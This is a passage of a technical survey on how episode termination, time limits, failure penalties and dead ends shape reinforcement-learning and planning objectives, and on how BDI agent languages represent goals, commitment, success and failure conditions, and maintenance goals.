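Kostrikov and colleagues then tested how well a learner could do from the bias alone. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls into a bad pose, and replaced the trained classifier with one that output 0.5 for every move. The learner therefore received the same positive reward at each step and no information from the expert. The learner still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than one that copied the expert's actions directly. A good score on Hopper is thus weak evidence that an imitation method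 has learned anything from its demonstrations.

The same formula failed on tasks that the robot should finish quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block or push it next to another, and with 600 human demonstrations the learner did not recover the demonstrated behaviour at all. Kostrikov and colleagues added an explicit absorbing state to the demonstrations and to the learner's own runs, and used the classifier to assign that state a reward too. With this change, the learner quickly picked up the task.

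Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned the problem into two diagnostic tests in *DERAIL*. In each, the agent can alternate between two states for ten steps or leave for a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should keep alternating in EarlyTerm+ and leave in EarlyTerm−. They trained each learning program with 15 random seeds. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while a third did the reverse.

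Freire and colleagues also tested a program that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The clips were all equally long and every step had the same reward, so every comparison was a tie and the program learned nothing. It kept the reward function it started with, which depended on the seed, and its results ranged from random to expert level.

This is the constant shift again, since comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests this may be partly why researchers in the area so often make all episodes the same length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes another way to handle the shift: continue each finished episode with endless steps in the absorbing state and fix their reward at zero. This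 gives the learned rewards a common zero point.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy can fail when an episode can end in more than one way. Their absorbing state looks the same however the learner got there, so a large reward for being in it can attract the learner to bad endings as well as good ones. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tests this in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, reaching the goal is the only event in the task that ends the episode. In the other three, the learner can also end it by opening the wrong door, opening two doors in the wrong order or touching lava. The table gives the share of runs in which the trained learner completed the task.

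| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Positive or negative: log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Positive rewards can discourage an agent from finishing its task. Jena and colleagues consider a perfect classifier that gives a fixed reward for each expert move and nothing for other moves. They calculate that when γ is above about 0.618, the agent gets more reward by repeating the last stretch of the route forever than by finishing. Most designers set γ close to 1.

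The case for the formula in the last row is weaker. Its lead over the always-negative reward is modest, and the results come from three random seeds with 20 runs each. Jena and colleagues call this kind of reward neutral because it can take either sign, but their argument for it also assumes a perfect classifier. Kostrikov and colleagues had already examined the same formula and found that most rewards are negative early in training, when the classifier easily tells the learner from the expert. The learner then tends to end episodes early, which is a problem in tasks like Hopper, where it should keep going. Jena and colleagues did not test any tasks of that kind.

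The problem also affects rewards that engineers write themselves. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) trained two learning algorithms to balance a simulated double pendulum, in episodes that end when it falls. With the usual positive rewards, their average scores were 5,500.9 and 8,662.3. When Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, which made them all negative, the scores fell to 35.6 and 35.5.

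The subtraction can change the optimal policy in a task that the learner can end, although Kobayashi, citing Ng and colleagues, says that in theory it should not. To count as potential-based shaping, the subtraction would need a large extra penalty on the final move, 990 if γ is 0.99. Without that penalty, each further step of balancing earns a negative reward and lying on the floor earns zero, so falling quickly is the better policy, and the algorithms had learned to do so.

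Kobayashi's remedy is to give the end of an episode a deliberately low value, whatever the rewards are. With it, the two algorithms scored 6,019.9 and 8,132.1 on the pendulum with negative rewards. It also worked on a real robot, a chain of five joints that hung from a bar and had to learn to swing. Rewards were always negative, and an episode ended if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. The robot learned to swing with the low value, but when the value after the end was set to zero, it learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. However, the remedy relies on most endings being failures, and it slowed one of the algorithms on a task in which a simulated arm has to reach a target.

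### Termination and time limits

Episodes also end for reasons unrelated to the task, most often because the experimenter wants to start a new run. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a common programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, distinguishes *termination*, which depends on the state the agent has reached, from *truncation*, which happens because time has run out.

The difference matters because most learners update their estimates using the value of the next state (*bootstrapping*). If s′ is terminal, the agent can earn nothing more, and the target for the update is just the reward r. If the experimenter only stopped the episode in s′, the agent could have gone on, and the target should be r + γV(s′). In *Gymnasium*'s example of a racing agent, the agent should optimise for exactly the set number of laps if the episode ends by termination, but drive as if the race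 continued if it ends by truncation.

Treating a time limit as a terminal state gives the learner contradictory data. Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step with γ = 0.99 and could walk forever. Its current posture is then worth 100. If the learner treats the time limit as terminal, the same posture is worth only about 9.6 when ten steps remain. A learner that observes the posture but not the clock has to fit both values with a single estimate.

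*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends including the time remaining in the state when the limit is part of the task, because the process is not Markov without it. The best action can then change as the deadline approaches, as it did for the office robot choosing between coffee and mail, and the agent may take more risks near the end. If the limit is only a training device, the paper recommends that the learner bootstrap from the estimated value of the state it has reached when time runs out.

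*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that treating the time limit as non-terminal significantly improved learning in simulated walking robots, especially those that reached the limit more readily. The limit was 1,000 steps by default, and some robots could also end an episode earlier through a natural terminal condition.

### When a goal need not be terminal

Goal and fail states don't strictly have to be terminal. A one-off task requires only that the robot be rewarded once, and a single bit of memory can ensure this. The state becomes (x, b), where x is the robot's cell and b is 0 until the first delivery and 1 from then on. The robot receives a reward of 1 only for a move that changes b from 0 to 1. In the example with two branches, A now has a value of 1 and B a value of 0.81, as with terminal delivery points, even though the robot keeps moving. The bit has to be part of the state because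 the reward in an MDP can depend on earlier history only through the state.

A second bit can record failure. Once it is set, the robot can no longer earn the reward for delivery, so the shortcut through the fail state is worth −0.3 even if the robot drives on to the delivery point. If the encoding penalizes each step, the penalties must stop when either bit is set, or the robot would keep accumulating them after its task was over.

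This approach enlarges the state space. One bit doubles the corridor from five states to ten, and a separate bit for each of ten parcels gives 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 states. Tulli and colleagues use the same construction for a robot that must pass through certain subgoals on its way to a goal. They add one binary feature per subgoal, reward the robot at the goal if all the features are on, and penalise it there if any is off. The final goal is still terminal, but the subgoals can't be, because the robot has to move on from them.

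If the robot can neither earn nor lose reward after delivery, every state with b = 1 has value zero, and the planner can merge them all into a single terminal state. Termination therefore implements the memory bit with the fewest states, but only if nothing that happens after delivery matters to the task.

With discounting, an absorbing goal doesn't need a reward of zero either. If the robot stays in cell 4 forever and receives a reward of 1 on arrival and on every later step, arriving is worth 10 instead of 1. When there are no other rewards or penalties, this multiplies every policy's value by 10, so their ranking doesn't change.

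A maintenance task, such as keeping a pole balanced, should not have a terminal goal state, because the agent is meant to stay in the good states and keep collecting the reward. If the designer of the two branches wanted repeated deliveries, 1.5 and 4.3 would be the right values and branch B the right choice.

Terminal fail states are still useful in maintenance tasks. If a robot earns 1 for each step on its feet and γ is 0.9, staying up forever has a discounted return of 10. A fall that ends the episode loses the robot all later reward, so the designer doesn't need to add a penalty. This task requires survival bias, which is why a constant positive reward worked so well for the Hopper learner.

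### What happens after the end

A planner ignores everything that happens after a terminal state. Suppose the robot can finish its delivery beside its charger or, one move sooner, in a doorway with a flat battery. The goal-reward encoding gives the doorway a higher value, because the discount favours the earlier arrival and the blocked door doesn't affect the value. The encoding also rates two falls down the stairs as equally bad if they happen at the same time, even if the robot lands on someone in one of them.

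A designer can bring such consequences back into the model in two ways. One is to give different terminal states different rewards on entry, so that the robot earns less for finishing in the doorway than beside the charger. The other is to change when the task ends, for example to when the robot has both delivered the parcel and returned to its charger, with a bit to record the delivery. Both work only for consequences the designer has thought of. A BDI program can instead attach success and failure conditions to a single goal, so that the agent drops that goal when either is met and carries on with its others.

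## What does the planner optimise when it may never reach the goal?

In the corridor every move succeeds, so a robot that starts in cell 2 is certain to deliver its parcel. Real robots are rarely certain to succeed. A wheel may slip near the stairs whichever way the robot goes, so the designer has to decide how much extra time or energy to accept for a smaller chance of falling.

### Stochastic shortest path problems

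Planning researchers usually write a task with a goal and step costs as a *stochastic shortest path problem*, which is an undiscounted MDP with a cost-free terminal goal state. The planner minimises the expected total cost of reaching that state. A policy is *proper* if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. The problem must meet two conditions that Hansen lists for undiscounted costs. At least one policy must be proper, and every improper policy must have infinite cost from at least one state.

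The first condition guarantees that a finite cost is achievable from every state, and the second that staying away from the goal never has the lowest cost. Hansen repeats an example with one state outside the goal, where one action leads to the goal at a cost of 2 and the other stays put at a cost of 1. Staying put once costs less than moving to the goal, but staying forever has infinite cost. Value iteration starting from zero gives an estimate of 1, then 2, and stays at 2, the correct value.

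Without the action that leads to the goal, the state becomes a dead end, and its estimated cost rises by 1 in every round without limit. Dead ends break the first condition, because no policy can reach the goal from them. If every policy might enter a dead end, every policy has infinite expected cost, even one that fails once in a million runs, so expected cost can't rank them. Making the dead end terminal, like the stairwell, keeps the sums finite but breaks the second condition, because failing now has a low cost.

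Kolobov and colleagues define three classes of problem with dead ends. In the mildest, the planner knows the starting state and some policy is certain to reach the goal from there, as in the corridor, so expected cost is still a sensible objective. Value iteration over all states never converges, because the cost estimates for dead ends keep rising, but a search outwards from the starting state can find the best policy, because the rising estimates steer it away from dead ends. In the other two classes, every policy risks reaching a dead end, and failure carries a finite penalty in one class and an infinite penalty in the other.

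### A price on failure

Kolobov and colleagues illustrate the finite penalty with someone who has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly get them there. An ordinary flight with a connection is much cheaper but may arrive too late. Missing the concert costs no more than the ticket, so the ordinary flight is the rational choice.

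The obvious way to model this is to charge a penalty D on entering a dead end, but that can make a state with some hope of success worse than a state with none. Suppose the only action in a state costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. Its expected cost is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε, which exceeds D however large D is. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up anywhere by paying D. The least expected cost J then satisfies

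$$J(s)=\min\Big\{D,\ \min_{a}\Big[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J(s')\Big]\Big\}$$

This has the same effect as giving every state an extra action that ends the task at a cost of D. The result is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, which standard algorithms can solve.

Suppose a robot can take route P, which costs 20 and succeeds with probability 0.99, or route Q, which costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.90. It incurs the route's cost whether or not it succeeds, plus a penalty D if it fails. The expected total costs are 20 + 0.01D for P and 5 + 0.10D for Q, so P is better if D exceeds 15 / 0.09 ≈ 167.

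| Penalty D | Best choice | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| below about 5.6 | give up at once | 0 |
| about 5.6 to 167 | Q | 0.90 |
| above about 167 | P | 0.99 |

If every run ends in success or failure, a reward of D for success ranks routes the same way as a penalty of D for failure, because the two totals always differ by D. So D is the value of reaching the goal, in the same units as the step costs, and it determines how much risk the planner accepts.

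This precision is an advantage over a bare goal such as "Deliver the parcel", which doesn't settle the choice between P and Q. If D is measured in minutes, a designer who sets it to 100 has decided that saving one parcel isn't worth 167 minutes of extra travel, and other people can see that figure and disagree with it.

But the designer has to set the penalty, and perhaps nobody knows what it should be. An injury to someone at the foot of the stairs has no obvious price, unlike a concert ticket. To choose between P and Q, the designer only needs to know whether the penalty is above or below 167, but finding that threshold requires comparing the routes, and a large problem has many such thresholds. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, objects that the relationship between the penalty and the resulting probability of failure is unclear.

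Tests in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) support this objection. In one problem, a vehicle crosses a grid where its tyres may go flat and most of the spares lie along a longer route. The planner had both a failure penalty and a minimum probability of success. With a penalty of 100, the vehicle always reached the goal, whatever the minimum. With a penalty of 50, it succeeded about 94% of the time even when the minimum was 15%.

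Even an exact penalty sometimes doesn't determine how much risk of failure the planner takes. Kolobov and colleagues give an example with a penalty of D = 4, in which one action costs 3 and always succeeds, while another costs 1 and succeeds half the time. Both have an expected total cost of 3, so the planner may return either.

### Success before cost

For a climb of Mount Everest, Kolobov and colleagues treat the penalty as infinite. Every policy then has infinite expected cost, so they rank policies by the probability of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties.

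Under this rule P always beats Q, even if P costs 2,000. At that cost, a finite penalty D would have to exceed 22,000 to give the same answer. So a designer who puts success first still penalises failure, with a penalty that no cost can outweigh. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) describes someone at home at 11 in the morning who must be at the airport by 11 at night. A planner that puts success first always leaves now, because leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999 and leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998.

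Finding the highest probability of reaching the goal is harder than it looks. In *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) express this objective as an undiscounted reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Cycles have zero cost under this objective, so a policy that never reaches the goal doesn't have the infinite cost that a stochastic shortest path problem requires.

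The corridor shows the effect. Suppose the move from cell 3 to cell 4 succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise wrecks the robot. The best achievable probability of success is then 0.9 from each of cells 1, 2 and 3. The Bellman equations for these cells are

$$V(3)=\max\{0.9,\,V(2)\},\qquad V(2)=\max\{V(1),\,V(3)\},\qquad V(1)=\max\{0,\,V(2)\}$$

The equations hold whenever all three values equal the same number between 0.9 and 1. Value iteration converges to 0.9 if it starts from 0, but it stays at 1 if it starts there, which wrongly implies that delivery is certain.

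Even the correct values aren't enough to identify a good policy. In cell 3, moving right has value 0.9, and so does moving left, because cell 2 has value 0.9. A policy that moves back and forth between the two cells therefore looks optimal at every step but never delivers the parcel. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives a similar example, in which an action that leaves the agent where it is appears to have a 95% chance of success.

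This problem especially affects efficient search methods, because they need starting estimates that are never too low. One remedy is to search, remove the cycles in which states support each other's estimates, and search again. Steinmetz and colleagues developed a variant that increased coverage (the share of problems solved) by 32% on their test problems with cycles. The problem does not arise if the robot has a limited budget and every action uses some of it, because no state can then recur.

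Costs can also remove the cycles. Teichteil-Königsbuch first computes P*(s), the highest probability of success from each state, and keeps only the actions that preserve it. Among these, he minimises the average cost of successful runs. To average over those runs alone, the planner replaces each transition probability by the probability of that transition given eventual success:

$$T'(s,a,s')=\frac{T(s,a,s')\,P^{*}(s')}{P^{*}(s)}$$

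The planner excludes dead ends because their P* is zero. If every move has a positive cost, looping forever adds unlimited cost, so the second stage rules it out.

Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, also choose the lowest-cost policy among those most likely to succeed, but they include the costs of failed runs up to the dead end. Suppose two routes each succeed with probability 0.9. The first can fail only on its opening move, which costs 1, and the rest of the route costs 9. The second costs 9.5 in total and can fail only at the very end. The 2012 criterion selects the second route because its successful runs cost 9.5, compared with 10 on the first. The 2017 criterion selects the first because its average cost over all runs is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, compared with 9.5 on the second.

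Part of a theorem by Kolobov and colleagues states that finite and infinite penalties give the same optimal policies once D is large enough. The same two routes are a counterexample. A large enough D does make the planner maximise its probability of success, but here it adds the same 0.1D to both routes, so the planner still chooses the first under the finite penalty. Under their infinite-penalty rule, which breaks ties by the cost of successful runs, it chooses the second.

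In practice the two rules often agree. Kolobov and colleagues tested both on 21 problems from planning competitions, and a penalty D of 500, which they chose by inspecting the problems, produced policies that were optimal under both. Solving the version with the finite penalty was at least ten times faster. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of 1.5 at most, because the program recognised most dead ends early and immediately assigned them the full penalty. But they knew of no principled way to choose D.

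Discounting is a less reliable substitute. Teichteil-Königsbuch built a small grid in which doors could close permanently, and the safer route led to higher running costs if its doors closed. Discounted planners counted those costs and missed the policy with the highest probability of success, even with γ above 0.99. On two competition problems, these planners found the best policy, but only when γ was high enough, and the required value can't be known in advance. Trevizan and colleagues report that their criterion allows solution methods up to ten times faster than the previous best.

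### A limit on the risk

Otsubo considers that policies that maximise success may be too cautious, and instead minimises cost subject to a cap on the probability of failure. With a cap of 5%, P is allowed and Q isn't, but the planner can do better than P by choosing between them at random. If it takes Q with probability 4/9 and P otherwise, it fails exactly 5% of the time and the expected cost falls from 20 to about 13.3. Otsubo shows that the optimal policy is generally a probability distribution over deterministic policies, as it is here.

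A cap may be easier to state than a penalty, since people often have a failure rate in mind, but it still implies a penalty. Shifting from P towards Q saves 167 in cost for each additional failure, so the lottery is optimal only for someone whose penalty for a failure is exactly 167. P is better if the penalty is higher, and Q is better if it is lower.

Freire and Delgado, in *GUBS*, give the goal priority, but not absolute priority. A run's utility is u(C), which falls as its cost C rises, plus a fixed bonus K if the run reaches the goal. Suppose u lies between 0 and 1, and a run that never reaches the goal accumulates cost forever and so has u = 0. A policy that succeeds with probability p is then worth between Kp and (K + 1)p. The chosen policy must therefore have at least K / (K + 1) times the highest available probability of success. Q's probability of success is 0.90 / 0.99 = 10/11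 of P's, so any K above 10 guarantees that P is chosen over Q.

Crispino and colleagues note that most other ways of trading success against cost lack such a guarantee. A fixed penalty can't provide it for every problem, because large enough step costs can outweigh the penalty. According to *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, the disadvantage of GUBS is that its optimal policies are not Markovian. The best action can depend on the cost already incurred, so the planner has to track that cost as well as the state.

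Roche and colleagues object to counting the cost of failed runs at all. In their example, a safe route always succeeds and costs 20. A risky route succeeds 40% of the time at a cost of 25 and otherwise fails after a cost of 5. With a penalty of 10 for failure, the risky route has an expected total of 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19, so it is preferred even though it is slower when it succeeds. This is a mistake only if the penalty is too low or the cost of failed runs doesn't matter. If the figures are all money the operator pays, 19 is better than 20. A penalty above about 11.7 would make the safe route the better choice.

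They have in mind cases such as firefighting drones, where a crashed drone's flying time contributes nothing. Their planner takes a minimum probability of success from the operator and minimises the average cost of successful runs. Compared with the safest policies, it reduced that cost by an average of 10–23% on nine tyre problems and 23–50% on seven problems in which an agent must cross a river. They acknowledge that the comparison favours their planner because the others don't optimise this measure.

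Their objective can also favour a policy that almost always fails, because failed runs don't count towards the average cost. On the tyre problem described above, the safest policy always succeeds, at a cost of 47.1. With the minimum success rate set at 2%, their planner returned a policy that succeeds 2% of the time, at a cost of 28.4 per successful run. Only the operator's minimum prevents the planner from choosing a policy that almost always fails.

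## How does a BDI agent represent a goal?

A planner with a finite penalty D for failure stops pursuing its goal when it reaches a terminal state, or when continuing would incur a penalty greater than D. A BDI agent's goal usually has no such penalty, so the agent needs another rule for when to stop. Logicians made that rule part of the definition of a committed goal, and BDI languages implement it to very different extents.

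### Desires, goals and intentions

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) distinguishes an agent's goals from its desires and intentions. Desires can conflict. For example, a robot may want to be at the delivery point at noon and also want to be at its charger at noon. Goals are desires the agent has chosen. They must be consistent with each other, and the agent must believe it can achieve them. Intentions are goals the agent has committed to pursuing.

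Their logic represents beliefs, goals and intentions as sets of possible worlds. Each world is a tree that branches into the future. In a belief world, the branches are the courses of action the agent thinks it can take, such as going left or right from each of the middle cells of the corridor. A goal world can be a smaller tree that keeps only the branches the agent desires, such as those that reach cell 4. An intention world can be smaller still and keeps the branches the agent has committed to attempting.

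Every belief world must contain a goal world, but there can also be goal worlds that match no belief world. Rao and Georgeff use these extra goal worlds to separate goals from side effects. For example, an agent may believe that having a tooth filled always hurts and have the goal of a filling without having the goal of pain, because the filling is painless in one of its goal worlds. A less plausible consequence of the logic is that the agent has every logical truth as a goal and an intention.

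Other authors distinguish desires, goals and intentions differently. Agiollo and Omicini treat desires as the agent's goals and move directly from them to intentions. Leask notes in *GROVE* that "goal" can mean something close to a desire or to a chosen course of action, and adds that goals needn't be a subset of desires, since a desire may be too general to act on directly. Braubach and Pokahr observe in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals* that software engineers reduced the goal to a short-lived event.

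### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, analyse intention by specifying when an agent can drop its goals. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, restate the central definition in a slightly different form. An agent has a *persistent goal* p, for a reason q, if

$$\mathrm{BEL}(\neg p)\;\wedge\;\mathrm{GOAL}(\Diamond p)\;\wedge\;\Big[\mathrm{GOAL}(\Diamond p)\ \text{ until }\ \mathrm{BEL}(p)\vee\mathrm{BEL}(\Box\neg p)\vee\mathrm{BEL}(\neg q)\Big]$$

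Here ◇p means that p will be true at some time, and □¬p means that p will be false from now on. The agent believes that p is false and has the goal of making it true. It keeps that goal at least until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that the reason q no longer holds. For the delivery robot, p is at(4) and q might be that the customer still wants the parcel. An intention to carry out an action is a persistent goal to have done it knowingly, so doing it by accident doesn't fulfil the intention.

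Leask's example of a Mars rover shows why the conditions for dropping an intention depend on the goal and not the plan. The rover tries to collect a rock but finds that it is the tip of an enormous boulder, so it should abandon the intention as impossible. Later, as the rover backs up to a collection bin, its wheels slip and a rock falls in. It should drop its intention to deposit that rock because the goal has been achieved, even though the plan never finished. Another rock has fallen on the ground, so the plan for depositing it no longer works. That goal hasn't been achieved but may still be achievable, so the rover should keep it and change the plan.

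All the conditions depend on what the agent believes. A robot whose faulty sensor places it in cell 4 will drop its goal while the parcel is still in cell 3. Beliefs can also differ between agents, which causes trouble when they work together. Levesque and colleagues consider a driver, A, who is leading another driver, B, until B knows the way home. If A realises that it doesn't know where B lives, it can drop the goal and speed away. They therefore define a joint commitment that keeps the same p and changes only the rule for stopping, so that an agent that privately discovers success or impossibility must then make it known to the other.

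Rao and Georgeff define three strengths of commitment to an intention.

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | If someone bricks up the delivery point | If the customer cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | keeps trying | keeps trying |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible | may stop | keeps trying |
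| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | may stop | may stop |

The open-minded robot may stop in the bricked-up case because the logic doesn't allow an agent to have a goal that it believes it can't achieve. An agent that stops believing a goal is possible therefore loses that goal.

If the agent's beliefs are always true, Rao and Georgeff's single-minded commitment corresponds to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal without the reason q, which Cohen and Levesque call fanatical, and open-minded commitment corresponds to the version with q. Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of beliefs and goals, whereas Rao and Georgeff treat it as a third basic attitude, so they can vary the commitment rule without redefining intention.

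These rules constrain an agent but don't specify how it could satisfy them. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. Together with blind commitment, this implies that the agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't depend on whether the agent acts on its intentions. If someone permanently bricks up the delivery point, a blindly committed robot can satisfy both assumptions only by falsely believing that it has made the delivery.

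The rules also set no limit on effort, so a single-minded robot, unlike the planner with a finite penalty, keeps trying as long as it believes delivery is possible.

### Goals as events

AgentSpeak, one of the most frequently cited BDI languages, stores very little of this. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, contrast *declarative* goals, which are states of affairs such as not being thirsty, with *procedural* goals, which are tasks such as drinking water. A goal in AgentSpeak is procedural. It is an event that triggers a plan-rule, such as

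`deliver : at(2) ← right; right`

While the plan runs, the interpreter keeps the event on a stack with the plan's remaining steps. When the steps run out, the goal is finished. If a wheel slips on the second move and the program doesn't register an error, the plan ends with the robot in cell 3 and the interpreter treats the delivery as done. If someone carries the robot to cell 4 after the first move, the interpreter still tries to move it right. The interpreter has no record that `deliver` concerns cell 4, though the programmer knows it does. Renaming the event `at(4)` wouldn't help if the interpreter only used the name to find a matching rule.

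Commitment is also weak in AgentSpeak. According to Sardina and Padgham, an agent may drop a whole intention as soon as it can't take the next step, even if the obstacle is temporary or another plan would work.

### Success and failure conditions in CAN

The language CAN adds a construct with three parts: a success condition, a program for achieving it and a failure condition. The delivery becomes

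`Goal(at(4), deliver, at(0))`

Sardina and Padgham refine the language in a version called CANPLAN2. Suppose its plan library contains the rule above and a second one for cell 3, where `clear` pushes an obstacle aside:

`deliver : at(3) ← clear; right`

Starting in cell 2, the program runs as follows:

1. The interpreter adopts the goal if the agent believes neither at(4) nor at(0) and has a rule for `deliver`.
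2. It collects all the rules for `deliver`, selects one whose context condition holds and keeps the others in reserve. In cell 2 it selects the first rule.
3. It carries out one step, and the robot moves to cell 3.
4. A box now blocks the way, so the next step can't go ahead. The interpreter looks for a rule in reserve that can. The context condition of the second rule now holds, so the robot pushes the box aside and moves right.
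5. The agent believes at(4). The goal succeeds, and the interpreter discards any steps that remain. The same would happen if someone had carried the robot there.

If the agent comes to believe at(0) partway through the plan, the goal fails and the interpreter again discards the remaining steps. If the goal was a step in a larger plan, that plan is blocked and the interpreter can look for an alternative. If the steps run out and neither condition holds, perhaps because a wheel slipped, the interpreter starts `deliver` again. This restart is the main gain over AgentSpeak, which treats finishing the plan as achieving the goal.

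At step 4, the agent may have no other usable rule. CANPLAN, the predecessor of CANPLAN2, dropped the blocked plan even then. A CANPLAN2 agent keeps the plan and waits, since the box may go away.

An agent can also persist too long with a goal that serves another goal. Sardina and Padgham describe an agent that wants to quench its thirst and goes to a shop for a can of soda, but the shop has only water. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst. A CAN or CANPLAN agent may wait indefinitely for soda. A CANPLAN2 agent drops the goal of buying soda and buys water, because water also quenches its thirst.

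The failure condition can cover both cases where the goal has become impossible and cases where there is no longer a reason to pursue it. In another example, a cleaning robot adopts the goal of a clean room when it is idle and the room is dirty, and its failure condition is that it has other work. The robot should then stop, even though nothing has gone wrong. However, the programmer has to anticipate each such condition. A single-minded agent in Rao and Georgeff's logic drops any goal it no longer believes possible, but the delivery program tests only at(0), so a bricked-up delivery point would leave it retrying or waiting forever.

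### Success and failure conditions compared with terminal states

The success condition at(4) matches the corridor's goal state, and the failure condition at(0) matches its fail state. Meeting either condition ends only that one goal, while reaching a terminal state ends the whole decision problem. If the robot also has to recharge its battery, the interpreter removes the delivery goal when the robot reaches cell 4 and leaves the recharging goal unchanged.

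An MDP with memory bits that record finished jobs can also carry on, but the solver has to compute a value for every combination of finished and unfinished jobs. The BDI interpreter only deletes an item. It skips that computation because it doesn't compare the combinations, so it may miss the best order for the jobs.

A failure condition ends the pursuit of a goal but does not steer the robot away from failure. If a plan-rule led down the stairs, the interpreter would carry it out and then report that the goal had failed. The robot avoids the stairwell only because the programmer wrote plans that avoid it. Similarly, ending the task at the stairwell was not enough in the MDP with step costs, which needed an extra penalty to keep the robot away. Instead of a penalty, a BDI program uses plans or, as described below, a maintenance goal.

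### The life cycle of a goal

Once a goal is an item in its own right, the agent can do more with it than pursue it to the end. Braubach and Pokahr describe a widely used life cycle in which an adopted goal is in one of three states. It is *active* if the agent may run plans for it, an *option* if the agent has decided not to pursue it for now, and *suspended* if its context condition doesn't currently hold. The operations on the delivery goal then look like this:

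| Operation | Effect on the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | The agent stores it, as an option or active | A customer asks for a delivery |
| Suspend | The agent keeps it but stops working on it | Cleaners close the corridor |
| Resume | The agent makes it active again | The corridor reopens |
| Abort | The agent stops its plan and removes it before it has succeeded or failed | The customer cancels |
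| Drop | The agent removes it, for whatever reason | The robot believes it is in cell 4 |

In the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), an early BDI architecture, a plan that posts a subgoal has to wait until the agent has finished processing it, according to Braubach and Pokahr. The plan can't suspend the subgoal or cancel it from outside.

Braubach and Pokahr want an agent to save its progress on a goal so that it can resume from the same point. If the robot stopped with one move to the right remaining and someone has since put it back in cell 2, the saved plan will leave it in cell 3. The agent therefore has to check a saved plan against its current beliefs. Without that check, a CAN agent would at least detect the error afterwards, using the goal's success condition.

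An agent can also keep a goal when it has no plans left for it, though not in every BDI system. In PRS, a goal ends when no applicable plan is left, so the robot that someone moved to cell 1, where no rule applied, would lose its goal. Braubach and Pokahr extend Jadex, another BDI system, so that a goal can stay active without a plan. They distinguish *long-term goals*, for which the agent expects to find a plan later, from *interest goals*, which it doesn't expect to be able to advance at all. Their example of an interest goal is that one's football team should win. Such a goal still affects behaviour, because the agent will avoid adopting conflicting goals unless they are more important.

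### Achievement and maintenance goals

Delivering the parcel is an *achievement goal*, which the agent drops once the condition is true. A *maintenance goal* is a condition that the agent should keep true, such as having enough charge to get back to base. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, write the two kinds as

$$\text{achieve}(k,S,F)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{maintain}(k,m,S,F)$$

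where k is the context in which the goal applies, S is the success condition and F the failure condition. The maintenance goal has the extra condition m, which the agent tries to keep true until it believes S or F. "Success" has a different meaning here. It means that the goal has served its purpose, for example because the robot is back at base and no longer needs the charge.

A maintenance goal is usually in the *monitoring* state, which achievement goals don't have. In this state, the agent runs no plan for the goal but keeps checking whether m is true. In *reactive* maintenance, if the agent comes to believe that m is false, it adopts an achievement goal of making m true again, and returns to monitoring when that succeeds. In *proactive* maintenance, the agent also predicts whether m will stay true, and adopts a preventive achievement goal if it expects m to become false. If the agent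 suspends a maintenance goal, it stops checking m and aborts any repair under way.

Reactive maintenance doesn't help when the agent can't undo the damage. A robot that waits until it has too little charge to reach base will be stranded, and one with the maintenance goal of staying out of the stairwell will detect the violation only after it has fallen. Both need proactive maintenance, which depends on predicting the effects of the agent's actions. Harland and colleagues leave this prediction to the designer and expect it to be imperfect and to extend only a limited way into the future. In an MDP, the transition probabilities provide the information needed for such predictions.

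The logical accounts fit maintenance goals less well. Rao and Georgeff assume that an agent eventually gives up every intention, including intentions to maintain something, so a robot could not intend to keep its battery charged indefinitely. They note that restricting the assumption to intentions about actions would avoid this problem.

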